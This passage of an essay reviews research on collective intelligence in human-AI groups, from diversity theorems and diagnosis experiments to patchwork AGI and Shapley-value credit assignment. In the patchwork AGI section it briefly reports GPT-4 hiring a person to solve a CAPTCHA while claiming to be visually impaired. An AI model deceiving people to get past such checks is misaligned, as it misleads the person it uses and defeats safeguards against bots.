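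The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked this summary in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, but that wherever one solver is stuck, another can improve. A large random team will then contain nearly every kind of solver, so it almost never gets stuck. The pool is also so large that it contains many copies of the single best solver. These copies fill the "best" team, which can therefore do no better than one of its members. Thompson concluded that the mathematics is nearly trivial once this is clear, and that it does not support claims about real groups of people.

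She is right about people, since an employer who hires the ten best applicants does not get the same person ten times. But a firm that picks the AI model with the highest test score and runs ten copies of it does get ten identical members, which makes the theorem a rather better guide to buying AI than to hiring. The theorem favours variety, not people as such, so the random team could consist of ten different AI systems, provided that each can make progress where another is stuck. However, in the research that *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* covers, groups whose members differ too much lose more to friction than they gain in ideas.

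### A guessing game

Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, tested people against varied AI systems. Players tried to find a hidden word, such as "compass" or "satellite", and after each guess they saw a score for how close it was in meaning. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. After each round, the next player saw only the best guess so far and its score. In some games a different person played each round. In others Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played every round, and in mixed games each round was assigned at random to a person or Gemini. The people did not know that some guesses might come from an AI.

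Li and colleagues averaged the best score in each round over all rounds and games. They also measured what share of the words in a game were distinct.

| Players | Average best score | Share of different words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.08 | 0.29 |
| Gemini only | 65.25 | 0.37 |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.83 | 0.37 |
| People and Gemini | 87.76 | 0.58 |

The mixed human-AI groups also beat the groups of people, but mainly by being faster. The human groups improved sharply around the seventh and eighth rounds and had caught up by the end. Gemini on its own stopped improving after about the fifth round. In 99 percent of its rounds, it mostly tried words close to the hint, whether the hint was good or bad, while people stayed near good hints and moved away from bad ones. When the hidden word was "compass", Gemini got stuck among terms such as musical instruments.

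In the mixed groups, individual people scored about the same as they did in all-human groups, while Gemini scored much better than it did with other copies of itself. The people were therefore part of the locus of intelligence in this game, because they got the group out of dead ends that the model could not leave on its own.

Adding a second AI model to increase variety closed about a third of the gap between Gemini alone and the human-AI groups. Making Gemini's output more random produced slightly more varied words but no better scores, as one would expect if the variety has to be relevant to the problem. Showing the model every earlier guess did not help, nor did letting the agents pass on written advice.

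These results do not rule out a fully artificial group that does as well. Li and colleagues tested only two models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from June 2025, is well behind the best systems of December 2026. The changes they describe did not include an instruction to abandon an unpromising area and start elsewhere, which is roughly what the people did. The task also involved only single words, and they acknowledge that writing and scientific discovery are much richer.

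On more open-ended tasks, teams of AI agents have outdone human teams at producing new ideas. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compared 4,541 ideas from AI teams with 341 from human teams on six problems. The AI teams' ideas were more creative by about one and a half standard deviations, a very large difference. They were more novel and about as useful. Both kinds of team did better when their conversations ranged widely, so AI agents can evidently supply some of this variety. But the study compared AI teams with human teams, so it doesn't show whether adding a person would have improved the AI teams.

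### Pooled diagnoses

Nikolas Zöller and colleagues found a similar advantage for mixed groups in medicine. In *Human–AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes* (2025), they used 2,133 written case descriptions, for which physicians had given 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. They had five language models diagnose the same cases and combined the ranked lists from different sets of physicians and models. The participants did not confer, so this is a wisdom-of-crowds experiment that uses diagnoses instead of numerical estimates.

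Groups of physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models or all five models together. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different kinds of errors. When the models missed a diagnosis, physicians had often named it. The comparison with all five models shows that they did not supply everything the physicians did.

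But the five models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models will miss fewer diagnoses, leaving physicians fewer errors to correct. The result will hold only if physicians correctly diagnose a good share of the cases these models still miss. A model trained differently might also get those cases right. The written cases leave out whatever a doctor learns by examining a patient, so the study may understate what physicians contribute in a clinic.

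### A networked science team

The third experiment is closest to the research team of five scientists and a few dozen agents. In *Networked Intelligence*, Choudhury, Czajka and colleagues (2026) describe Mycelium, a system they built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Mycelium keeps a shared record of a team's observations and hypotheses, and passes one member's finding to another when it is relevant to the other's work. The paper defines the value of passing on a finding as the expected benefit of the recipient's best action with the finding, minus the expected benefit of their best action without it. A finding that leads a biologist to choose a better experiment therefore has a positive value.

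Three biologists used Mycelium for a week to study why a bacterium accumulates gluconate, a chemical it makes from sugar. Each worked separately with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. One noticed that the genes for reabsorbing gluconate were not switching on as expected. Mycelium passed this observation to a second biologist, who had found that the matching proteins were not among the strongest signals in their own data. Together, the results suggested that the team should focus more on how the cells retain and reabsorb gluconate and less on how they make it.

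For comparison, Choudhury and colleagues gave the same data to two lone agents that used the same model at a higher effort setting. They listed 26 claims, hypotheses and decision rules and scored how fully each run had developed them. The team with Mycelium produced 25 of them, while the lone agents produced 17 and 18. Seventeen of the team's items were ready to guide an experiment, compared with 9 and 11 for the lone agents. The lone agents were nearly as specific as the team on the ideas they did find. The team missed only the problem that the bacterium needs oxygen while the laboratory's automated platform is built for work without it, which one of the lone agents raised.

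Choudhury and colleagues evaluated their own system, and the three biologists are among the paper's authors. The paper does not identify who scored the ideas, and the scores measure how explicit and usable an idea was, not whether it was true. The team also had a week of three experts' time, which the lone agents lacked. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) warns of a similar problem in AI-only groups, which may beat a single agent just by using more computing, so it compares groups and single agents on equal budgets.

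The biggest gap in the evidence on replacement is that nobody ran Mycelium with AI agents in place of the biologists. The experiment changed both the people and the network, so the extra ideas could have come from either. Three agents with separate data and different instructions might have found many of the same ideas, and three agents built on different models might have found more.

Choudhury and colleagues concede that a single AI with room for all the data could in principle find the same connections as a network, but they think a network keeps an advantage in two cases. The first is when its members make independent errors, because a single model that goes wrong early tends to carry the mistake through everything that follows. This case does not require people, since they count specialised agents and tools, as well as human experts, among the possible sources of independent judgement.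 The second is when some of the evidence can't be put in one place, for legal reasons or because it exists only in somebody's head. For example, a technician may know from experience that an instrument drifts on humid days. A more varied set of AI models would still lack this information until the technician shared it or they could measure the drift themselves.

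## Whether a human-machine network was the first general intelligence

A word game or a set of diagnoses can show that people and AI models work well together on one kind of task. The claim that a network of people and machines was the first general intelligence is much bolder. Its defenders rarely spell out the argument, but it has roughly four steps:

1. Intelligence can belong to a system with many parts.
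2. Networks of people and machines perform well across as wide a range of tasks as any test of general intelligence demands.
3. They did so before any single AI system did.
4. So the first general intelligence beyond the individual person is a network of people and machines.

Evans and colleagues make the first step. They hold that even one person's intelligence is "a collective property", citing the knowledge people inherit through language instead of rediscovering it. Weyl makes the next two steps when he says that firms and democracies have been superintelligent for thousands of years. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) are more cautious in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay from Google DeepMind's new institute. They write that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. They therefore place AGI in the future, and their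 societies consist of agents, although they expect people to live in the same network.

The claim that intelligence may belong to a system is the easiest part of the argument to accept. Anyone who believes in distributed cognition can grant it, since a cockpit's pilots and instruments, which together keep track of landing speeds, are a modest example of such a system.

### Schneider's global brain argument

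In her own, related argument, Schneider explicitly assumes that AI will become "hyperintelligent" and that one or more hyperintelligent systems will grow into a global brain, which spreads across the internet and works with the main apps and search engines. She also assumes that people will become parts of this brain by acting as "d-nodes" (dynamical nodes), which send it information and receive feedback from it.

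"Hyperintelligent" covers both superintelligence and "savants", which are far better than people at some things and clearly worse at others. Schneider counts chatbots as savants, so she thinks hyperintelligent AI already exists. She also thinks many people are already d-nodes. When a social media user sends information to a platform, its algorithms use that information to choose what the user sees next, whereas a camera that films a beach only sends information. People don't need a brain implant to take part in this loop.

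She is less sure whether a global brain exists. By her definition, it would adapt as an economy does, draw on a large amount of internet content, have many of a human brain's abilities, and include people, sensors and data centres. It would also either pursue its own goals or be "leashed in", her term for serving an organisation that controls it. In January 2025 she could not tell whether one existed, partly because governments might keep theirs secret, but she expected one within five to ten years.

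On Schneider's account, people can easily be part of a global brain without being part of the locus of intelligence. Someone who watches short videos for an hour qualifies, because each swipe changes what comes next, but the system hardly depends on that person's judgement. Schneider worries about this herself. She notes that cells in a body give up freedoms that free-living cells have, and suggests that a global brain could become more efficient if people did the same.

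### Why any group with a person in it looks general

Suppose a competent adult works with a pocket calculator and is free to ignore it. If $s(t)$ is the score on a task $t$, then

$$s_{\text{pair}}(t) \ge s_{\text{person}}(t) \quad \text{for every task } t$$

because the person can always do the task alone. The pair therefore passes any test of general intelligence that the person passes. So does a person with a stapler. The inequality fails only if the partner gets in the way, for example by talking the person out of a right answer.

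Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably "trivializes" their own idea of general intelligence in a network of agents, because a system that can call on a person may reach general intelligence easily. In their view, what matters is how much the people do and decide.

A firm or state from before the computer age would also qualify as a general intelligence. The staff of a Victorian railway company could do accounts, settle disputes, design bridges and learn new jobs, and together they could build railways, which no individual could. Weyl gladly accepts this, but it implies that machines contributed nothing to achieving general intelligence and that the first general intelligence beyond the individual was probably a band of hunters.

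A stricter standard would count only tasks that no member can do alone. Tomašev and colleagues propose this as a way to recognise general intelligence in a network, provided the tasks cover enough different areas. This standard rules out the person with the stapler, but not the railway company. To credit the combination of people and machines, one would have to show that the network does things that neither the people nor the machines could do without the other. Zöller and colleagues compared the combination with people alone and with machines alone on written medical cases. A claim about general intelligence would need similar results across a very wide range of tasks.

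### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues are mainly interested in patchwork AGI that does not rely on people, in which specialised agents are general only as a group. In their example, one agent takes a request for a financial report and asks a second to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and a fourth, which can run code, looks for trends in those figures. The first agent then writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. A network with enough agents of enough different kinds might complete nearly any task this way.

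They expect economic incentives to favor this outcome. The best models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper agents that do one thing well enough and need ways to connect them. Shared technical standards make that easier. The network could become general gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for dividing up the work. Since there is no single system to test, people might not notice at first.

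In the weaker form of patchwork AGI, the agents are still in charge but hire people for narrow specialist tasks or jobs that require a body. Schneider mentions a similar, small-scale case in which GPT-4 hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots) and claimed to be visually impaired. The person supplied an ability GPT-4 lacked without knowing who the client was.

In a network of a hundred people and ten thousand agents, the people could choose which diseases to study and have the agents run the analyses, or the agents could choose and pay the people to carry samples between laboratories. Either network could be general, so if the first general intelligence was a human-machine network, that doesn't tell us which kind it resembled. Tomašev and colleagues describe both possibilities. Elsewhere in the same paper, they picture AGI as a "state of affairs", a mature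 economy of agents in which people mainly organise and verify the work.

### Whether single models got there first

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that single models had already achieved general intelligence. Earlier systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue did only what their engineers built them to do. The chatbots of 2023 could discuss almost any topic, work in dozens of languages and, most importantly, attempt new tasks that a user described or showed them with a few examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these chatbots to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but could already run many kinds of program. They thought critics should judge a system by what it can do rather than how it was built.

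Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote the 2026 essay in which AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents. Either his standard for AGI or his view of the models seems to have changed.

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no single model came close to having all the abilities AGI requires. Models could reason at PhD level about hard problems and still make embarrassing mistakes on easier ones, and most could not manage software tasks longer than about three hours. That three-hour limit is now out of date. Genewein and colleagues cite AI's translation of the programming tool Bun, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in geometry in one attempt.

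The unevenness is harder to judge. Google DeepMind evidently thinks something is still missing. Shane Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis introduced the DeepMind Institute with the words "As we near AGI", which implies that nobody has built it yet (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

Schneider considers chatbots general intelligences, along with dogs and octopuses, because they combine information from different areas and respond flexibly to new situations. She doubts that any AI system will ever match human abilities exactly, since nobody would slow down a chatbot's recall to make it more like a person's. AI could therefore go from being worse than people in some respects to being better in all of them without ever being equivalent to a person. If a single system had to match people exactly to count as a general intelligence, AI might never meet that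 standard.

Human groups came before single AI systems by any of these standards, but the claim is harder to make for human-AI collectives. If a collective is general because its AI is general, the AI was general at least as early, and if it is general because its people are, the result is trivial. The claim is interesting only if the generality comes from the combination and appeared before single models were general. Bratton and colleagues' societies of agents could still meet both conditions if AGI has not arrived yet, but Weyl's firms and democracies do not, because most of them needed no AI.

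### Whether a network is one intelligence

A test of general intelligence needs someone or something to take it. A client can give a firm a problem, and the firm can be good or bad at solving it. Nobody can give the world economy a problem in this way. Its members have different aims, and many work against each other. For instance, some teams of people and agents break into computer systems, while others defend them. The economy contains both skills, but that does not mean that one intelligence has both.

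Tomašev and colleagues distinguish group agents from markets. A fully automated firm could be a group agent with its own goals, while in a market, prices coordinate buyers and sellers who share no goal. Both can achieve things that no member could, but it is much more plausible to call the firm one intelligence. Evans and colleagues point out that a corporation or state has a single legal standing and acts in ways that no member fully controls. But they expect the wider network of people and AI to grow "like a city" rather than become a single "meta-mind", so on their account the whole network is a poor candidate for *the* first general intelligence.

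Requiring perfect unity would be too strict, because people have conflicting goals too. Someone who wants both to save money and to go on holiday is still one intelligence. But that person has to settle on something to do, whereas buyers and sellers in a market never have to agree on a common plan. The behavioural test from Jørgensen and colleagues is useful here because a group can pass it without perfect unity, as long as it acts like a single decision-maker.

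Networks are also hard to count in practice. Schneider points out that one app can serve several AI networks at once, some with hidden members, so even specialists may be unable to tell where a network begins and ends. If two networks share most of their parts, it may be impossible to say which came first.

These difficulties make it hard to identify a network that is both clearly one entity and able to do nearly everything. Most firms meet the first condition but do a fairly narrow range of work, while a whole economy meets only the second. A state, or a large laboratory that can hire whomever it needs, is probably the best compromise.

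### Debate inside a single model

Some evidence that intelligence is social comes from the reasoning of AI models. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the text that reasoning models write before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other areas to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for signs of conversation in the text, such as questions that a model then answered itself, changes of viewpoint and disagreements.

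The reasoning models' text was much more like a conversation. After the researchers controlled for length, questions with answers were about 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's text than in that of the ordinary model most closely related to it, and changes of viewpoint were about 21 points more common. When DeepSeek-R1 had to reword the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", Gemini identified seven points of view in its text. DeepSeek-R1 wrote alternatives from one of them, and from another it objected when an alternative added an idea missing from the original. Kim and colleagues call this a "society of thought".

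To find out whether the conversation helps, they altered a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 while it was working. They picked out an internal signal that tends to be active in conversations at words such as "Oh!", and strengthened or weakened it. The test was Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, one can reach 32:

$$(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4 = 32$$

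The model normally answered 27.1 percent of these 1,024 puzzles correctly. Strengthening the signal raised this to 54.8 percent, and weakening it lowered it to 23.8 percent.

Kim and colleagues also trained a very small model to play Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Questions and disagreements became more common in its output, though neither was rewarded. They also showed some models dialogues and others single-voice solutions to the same problems before training them. After 40 steps of training, the models that had seen dialogues solved about 38 percent of the puzzles, compared with 28 percent for the others. With a different small model, the figures were 40 percent and 18 percent after 150 steps.

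The training experiments used small models and simple tasks, so their results may not apply to the best current systems. The separate voices may also exist only in Gemini's reading of a model's text. Gemini was fairly good at estimating how many people had taken part in real debates from transcripts without names, but those debates had actual speakers. Strengthening the "Oh!" signal also made the model check its results more often, which could help even without a society of voices. In their statistical analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the effect to checking and similar habits, so checking is at most part of the explanation.

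In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in the internal activity of four models. They tracked eight roles, including a planner, an explorer and a verifier. These roles were not clearly better than randomly chosen patterns at predicting whether an answer would be correct, and they matched the written text only weakly. Adjusting the roles at particular points raised three models' accuracy by one to four percentage points but cut the fourth's from 53.0 to 38.5 percent. These results are a reason not to take the voices in the society of thought too literally, although the study is not a direct retest, because Herrmann and colleagues took their roles from a theory of how people solve problems.

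More generally, Quanta Magazine describes experiments in which models did just as well when researchers replaced their reasoning text with irrelevant text, and others in which rows of dots worked in place of the reasoning text. The researchers it interviewed accept that these findings may not hold for the newest models.

If Kim and colleagues are right, the exchange of views that good reasoning depends on can take place inside one machine, without people. Evans and colleagues imagine an agent creating a society of thought for a hard problem, and that society creating smaller ones for the parts it cannot solve.

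The result also makes it harder to say what evidence would count against the network view. If every capable model is a society, then the first general intelligence has to be a network, even if it is a single model on a computer in a locked room. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by not deciding whether the text is a group discussion or one mind simulating one.

### What people have contributed and what they still contribute

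Even the model in the locked room would owe much of its ability to people. Evans and colleagues stress that language models learn from the accumulated record of human communication, and they describe each of a model's internal numbers as "a compressed residue of communicative exchange". This is a good reason to give people much of the credit for whatever general intelligence a model has, but it does not imply that the model will keep needing them. For example, a model that has learned from a chemist's papers keeps what it learned after the chemist retires.

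Historical comparisons do not settle the matter either. Bratton and colleagues compare the present change to the origin of multicellular life, and an animal cannot do without its cells. But Evans and colleagues also use the example of Sumerian grain accounts. States still keep accounts but no longer need scribes to press them into clay, so a network can last much longer than any particular kind of member.

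Genewein and colleagues describe one reason why people might not remain part of human-machine networks. The steps in a job that still require a person become bottlenecks, which gives employers more reason to automate them. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. If that continued, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and less than a thousand dollars in ten, which could be less than the cost of a single day of an expert's time.

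## How to tell which part of a mixed system does the thinking

The locus of intelligence is the parts of a system that its success depends on, but "depends" can mean several things. Suppose a person answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, an AI system answers 80, and the two together answer 84. The person's contribution to the 84 can be anything from 0 to 32, depending on how we measure dependence.

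### Removal

The simplest test is to take the person away and see how far the score falls. It falls from 84 to 80, so the person is worth 4 points. Taking the AI away costs 24. If $v(N)$ is the score of the whole team $N$, the cost of removing member $i$ is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Removing a part can show that it is necessary, but not that it thinks. Unplugging the computer would cause the same 24-point drop, even though the power cable does no thinking. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors of a simulated chip one at a time and checked whether it could still start several video games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, while disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. A few transistors stopped only one game when disabled. They did simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that only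 that game happened to need, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading.

Removing one part at a time can also miss parts that matter. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a tiny network that played Space Invaders. Silencing one neuron barely changed the network's score, but when they silenced many different combinations of neurons and averaged the effects, that same neuron had the most influence. Similarly, if two good reviewers read every report in an office, either can go on holiday without harm because the other catches the mistakes. Testing whether a system needs people therefore means removing all of them together.

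### Replacement

The replacement test compares the person with the best substitute available at a similar or lower cost, because a part can be necessary but easy to replace, like a power cable. If a person raises an AI model's score from 80 to 84 and a second model would raise it just as much, removing the person lowers the score by 4 points, but replacing them with the second model leaves it at 84.

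The two tests' results can differ just as much for the AI. In Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025), access to GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points, compared with 23 for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. So GPT-4o added 29 points relative to no AI but only about 6 relative to the smaller model.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal test of whether an AI can replace a person who labels data, for example by rating the quality of a chatbot's answers. The test uses items that at least three people have labelled. Researchers draw three human labels for each item and measure how well the labels agree, then replace one label, chosen at random, with the AI's and measure again. They repeat this on many random samples, and by default the AI passes if they can be confident that it raises disagreement by less than 10 percent. In tests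 of 18 models on 20 datasets, the AI passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, or in 95 when each model used the prompting method that suited it best.

Passing shows only that an AI can stand in for one of three labellers, not that a firm could do without all three. The test also measures agreement rather than truth, so a model that shares people's mistakes can pass, and one that avoids them could fail. An earlier version, Calderon and colleagues' *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), explicitly accounts for the extra cost and effort of human labelling by deducting something from the human labeller's result, so a person has to beat the AI by some margin to be worth keeping.

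### Average credit

Removal gives strange results when several parts have the same strength. *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* (Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with four programs and three problems, here called A, B and C. Programs 2 and 3 came out first, then program 1, then program 4.

| Program | Problems it solves | Score alone | Cost of removal | Shapley value | Time-ordered credit |
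|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Programs 1, 2 and 3 solve two of the three problems between them, but removing any one of them costs nothing. For this reason, Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, recommended a measure that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had introduced in the 1950s. The Shapley value imagines the members of a team joining one at a time, notes how much each adds on arrival, and averages this over every possible order of joining:

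$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of members, $\pi$ is one order of joining, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of members who joined before $i$ in that order.

A person and an AI can join in only two orders. The person adds 60 if they come first and 4 if the AI is already there, for an average of 32. The AI adds 80 if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, for an average of 52. The two averages sum to the pair's score of 84.

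Now suppose the AI improves until it scores 95 alone, and 95.5 with the person.

| | Original AI | Improved AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60 | 60 |
| AI alone | 80 | 95 |
| Together | 84 | 95.5 |
| Cost of removing the person | 4 | 0.5 |
| Person's Shapley value | 32 | 30.25 |
| AI's Shapley value | 52 | 65.25 |

The person now makes almost no difference to the score, but their Shapley value has fallen by less than two points. Nearly all of that value, 30 points, comes from the order in which they join first, because in that order they always add 60, however good the AI is. Although the firm has the AI, that order measures how useful the person would be without it.

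A person's Shapley value can be large even when the person lowers the team's accuracy. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, cites a judgement task on which the AI alone was 73 percent accurate, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Removing the person would raise accuracy by 4 points, but the person's Shapley value is (55 − 4)/2, or 25.5. The value also depends on the score assigned to a team with no members. If the 100 questions in the first example were true-or-false, guessing would get about 50 right, and the person would get credit for only 7 of the 34 points the pair scored above guessing.

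The Shapley value is still a valid answer to a question about fairness. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) explains that it is the only rule that hands out the whole score, gives nothing to members who never add anything, treats interchangeable members equally, and gives the same total whether one credits two results separately or together. The paper also proves that any rule with these properties must ignore other ways of reaching the same result. Its example is a famous sum that Leonhard Euler worked out in 1735 using identities from Isaac Newton. A later proof of the same result using Pythagoras's theorem takes no credit away from Newton.

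The replacement test depends on these other ways. One could try to avoid the proof's conclusion by adding the substitute to the team as another member, but this does not help much. Suppose the original pair gains a program that does exactly what the person does. The team would then do just as well without the person. But members who duplicate each other's work share the credit for it, as *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) points out, so the person and the program each get about 20.7 points.

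### Information

The other tests need scores. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, instead measure how much of an outcome's uncertainty depends on the person. In the simplest case, a machine makes a recommendation $Y$, and a person sees it and decides the outcome $Z$. The person's share is

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

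$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for something certain. The bottom of the fraction is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows nothing about the case, and the top is the uncertainty that remains once they know the machine's recommendation. The share is 0 if the person always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the person's decisions have no connection with the recommendations.

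For example, suppose a machine recommends approving half of all applications, and an official reverses one recommendation in ten, changing approvals and rejections equally often. The outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, and about 0.47 bits remain after we know the recommendation. The official's share is therefore about 47 percent, much higher than the 10 percent of recommendations reversed.

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a model of a weapon that identifies targets but leaves the final decision to an operator. They assumed that the operator was rational and worked from different evidence than the machine but toward the same outcomes. Once the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20 percent. The operator could always overrule the machine but seldom had a good reason to.

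A larger human share of the decisions is not necessarily better. In a later experiment, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to pick out defective factory items, which appeared on a screen as rectangles that tended to be taller than the good ones. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified each item. Half of the students had a harder version of the task, in which they could reach a sensitivity of only about 1.0 on their own. With the better machine, which had a sensitivity of 2.3, these students should have taken a 12 percent share of the decisions, but they took 46 percent. They reached a sensitivity of 2.0 with its help, so they would have done better to copy the light.

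The measure captures influence, whether good or bad. An official who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets a share of 100 percent. An official who carefully checks a machine that is always right gets 0 percent, the same as one who approves everything unread. Telling those two apart requires other tests, such as planting errors in the machine's output.

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) divide what a person and an AI tell us about an outcome into four parts: what only the person provides, what only the AI provides, what both provide, and what appears only when the two are considered together. They call the last part synergy. A two-part password is an example, because neither half opens the account alone. They find signs of synergy in Riedl and Weidmann's data, where people improved with AI even on questions that the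 AI could not answer alone. But their definition also includes cases where the AI merely prompts people to remember something they already knew. The definition is reasonable, though synergy in this sense doesn't show that the pair beats the AI over the whole test.

### Other ways of being involved

All of these tests take the question as given, so in the example the scores give no credit to whoever thought of the 100 questions. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, tried to measure shaping goals and carrying them out separately in 638 conversations between people and chatbots. An AI judge traced each requirement for the finished work back to the messages that had led to it. People did 75 to 89 percent of the goal-shaping, and the chatbots did 96 to 99 percent of the execution. The chatbots contributed more to the details, and in data analysis they eventually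 introduced more requirements than their users. Many of these chatbots ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so the division may have changed since. These percentages don't show whether setting goals is enough to keep people in the locus of intelligence.

People are poor judges of how much they contributed to work done with an AI. When Kim, Mindel and colleagues showed ten users an analysis of their conversations, the users changed their estimates of who had contributed what by nearly two points on a five-point scale. *Nobody Did This* (2026) cites research in which workers often forgot whether an idea had come from them or an AI, especially when they had done some steps themselves and left others to the AI.

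Neither legal responsibility nor ordinary blame shows which part of a mixed system did the thinking. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) discloses that OpenAI's Codex helped to design the experiments, interpret the results and write much of the text, but it leaves responsibility for the claims with the named human authors. That is sensible, since a court can't hold Codex liable. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI that told a person to make money, in one version by hacking bank accounts. They judged the person who carried out the instruction to be the greater cause and more to blame, even when the AI had made the plan.

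### Whether the human past still contributes

The people who wrote an AI's training data are the hardest case for a removal test, because the result depends on what is removed. Without any past human writing to train on, the AI would lack nearly all of its abilities, but removing the writers now would not affect it.

Rules for assigning credit can count past contributions. *Souper-Model* (2025) describes Data Shapley, a method from Ghorbani and Zou that values each training example by how much it adds to a model's performance. Kotthoff and colleagues go further with time-ordered credit, which counts only the joining orders that match history. They wanted to reward old programs that had advanced the field before newer ones overtook them, often by building on them. If the person in the example always joins first, they get 60 points and the improved AI gets 35.5. But Kotthoff and colleagues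 accept the ordinary Shapley value as reasonable for judging how useful a program is overall, and keep the time-ordered version for deciding who deserves credit for an advance.

The same distinction is useful for training data. Newton contributed to Euler's 1735 proof, but he had been dead for eight years and wasn't working on the problem. In the cockpit that Hutchins described, the booklet of landing speeds is part of the system, but the engineers who calculated the speeds are not. If ice changes how the wing behaves, the pilots can respond, but the engineers' calculations don't adjust. Likewise, the people who wrote the training data are not current contributors, however much credit they deserve, because they can't apply their judgement to a new case. Someone who corrects a model's answers this week is contributing to the next model, and the replacement test is the right one for that person.

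### A working definition

A meaningful contributor is someone whose judgement improves outcomes often enough to matter, and whom no other available part of the system could replace. Judgement includes choosing well among an AI's suggestions. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) distinguishes acts that only allow a work to exist from those that shape it, and suggests that as AI makes options easy to produce, people may shape a work mostly by selecting and rejecting them. The coin-tossing official changes outcomes but does not improve them, so he does not meet the definition. Neither does the person in the judgement task who lowered the AI's accuracy from 73 to 69 percent.

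The stakes determine how often one part of the system must improve the result for its contribution to matter. An improvement of half a percentage point is trivial in a quiz, but over a million medical scans it could mean 5,000 more correct readings. An average can also hide a single decision that prevents a disaster. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) develops measures of human responsibility for individual past events.

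The word "available" makes the definition depend on the date and on what models cost. The person who adds 4 points to the original AI is a meaningful contributor as long as no affordable model can add the same 4 points. If such a model comes out next month, the person will no longer meet the definition, even though they are as good at the job as before.

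## When adding a person improves on the AI alone

A person who scores 60 alone and 75 with an AI's help benefits from augmentation, which means doing better with AI than without it. But if the AI scores 80 alone, the pair lacks complementarity, which means doing better together than either the person or the AI does alone. In that case, anyone who only wants right answers should use the AI without the person.

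Augmentation is easy when the AI is more accurate than the person, because the person can copy its answers. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) observe in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that this raises the question of why anyone would involve a person, unless law or ethics requires it.

Complementarity is an imperfect standard too. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out that two very poor performers can achieve it by doing slightly less badly together than either does alone. It also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time and effort needed to achieve it. But it is the right comparison for judging the locus of intelligence, because success can't depend on someone whose removal would raise the score.

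### How much weight a person's judgement deserves

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, wrote that businesses with two forecasts of the same thing usually kept the better one and discarded the other. They thought this unwise because the discarded forecast nearly always contained something useful, such as information not used in the other. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a smaller average squared error than either set.

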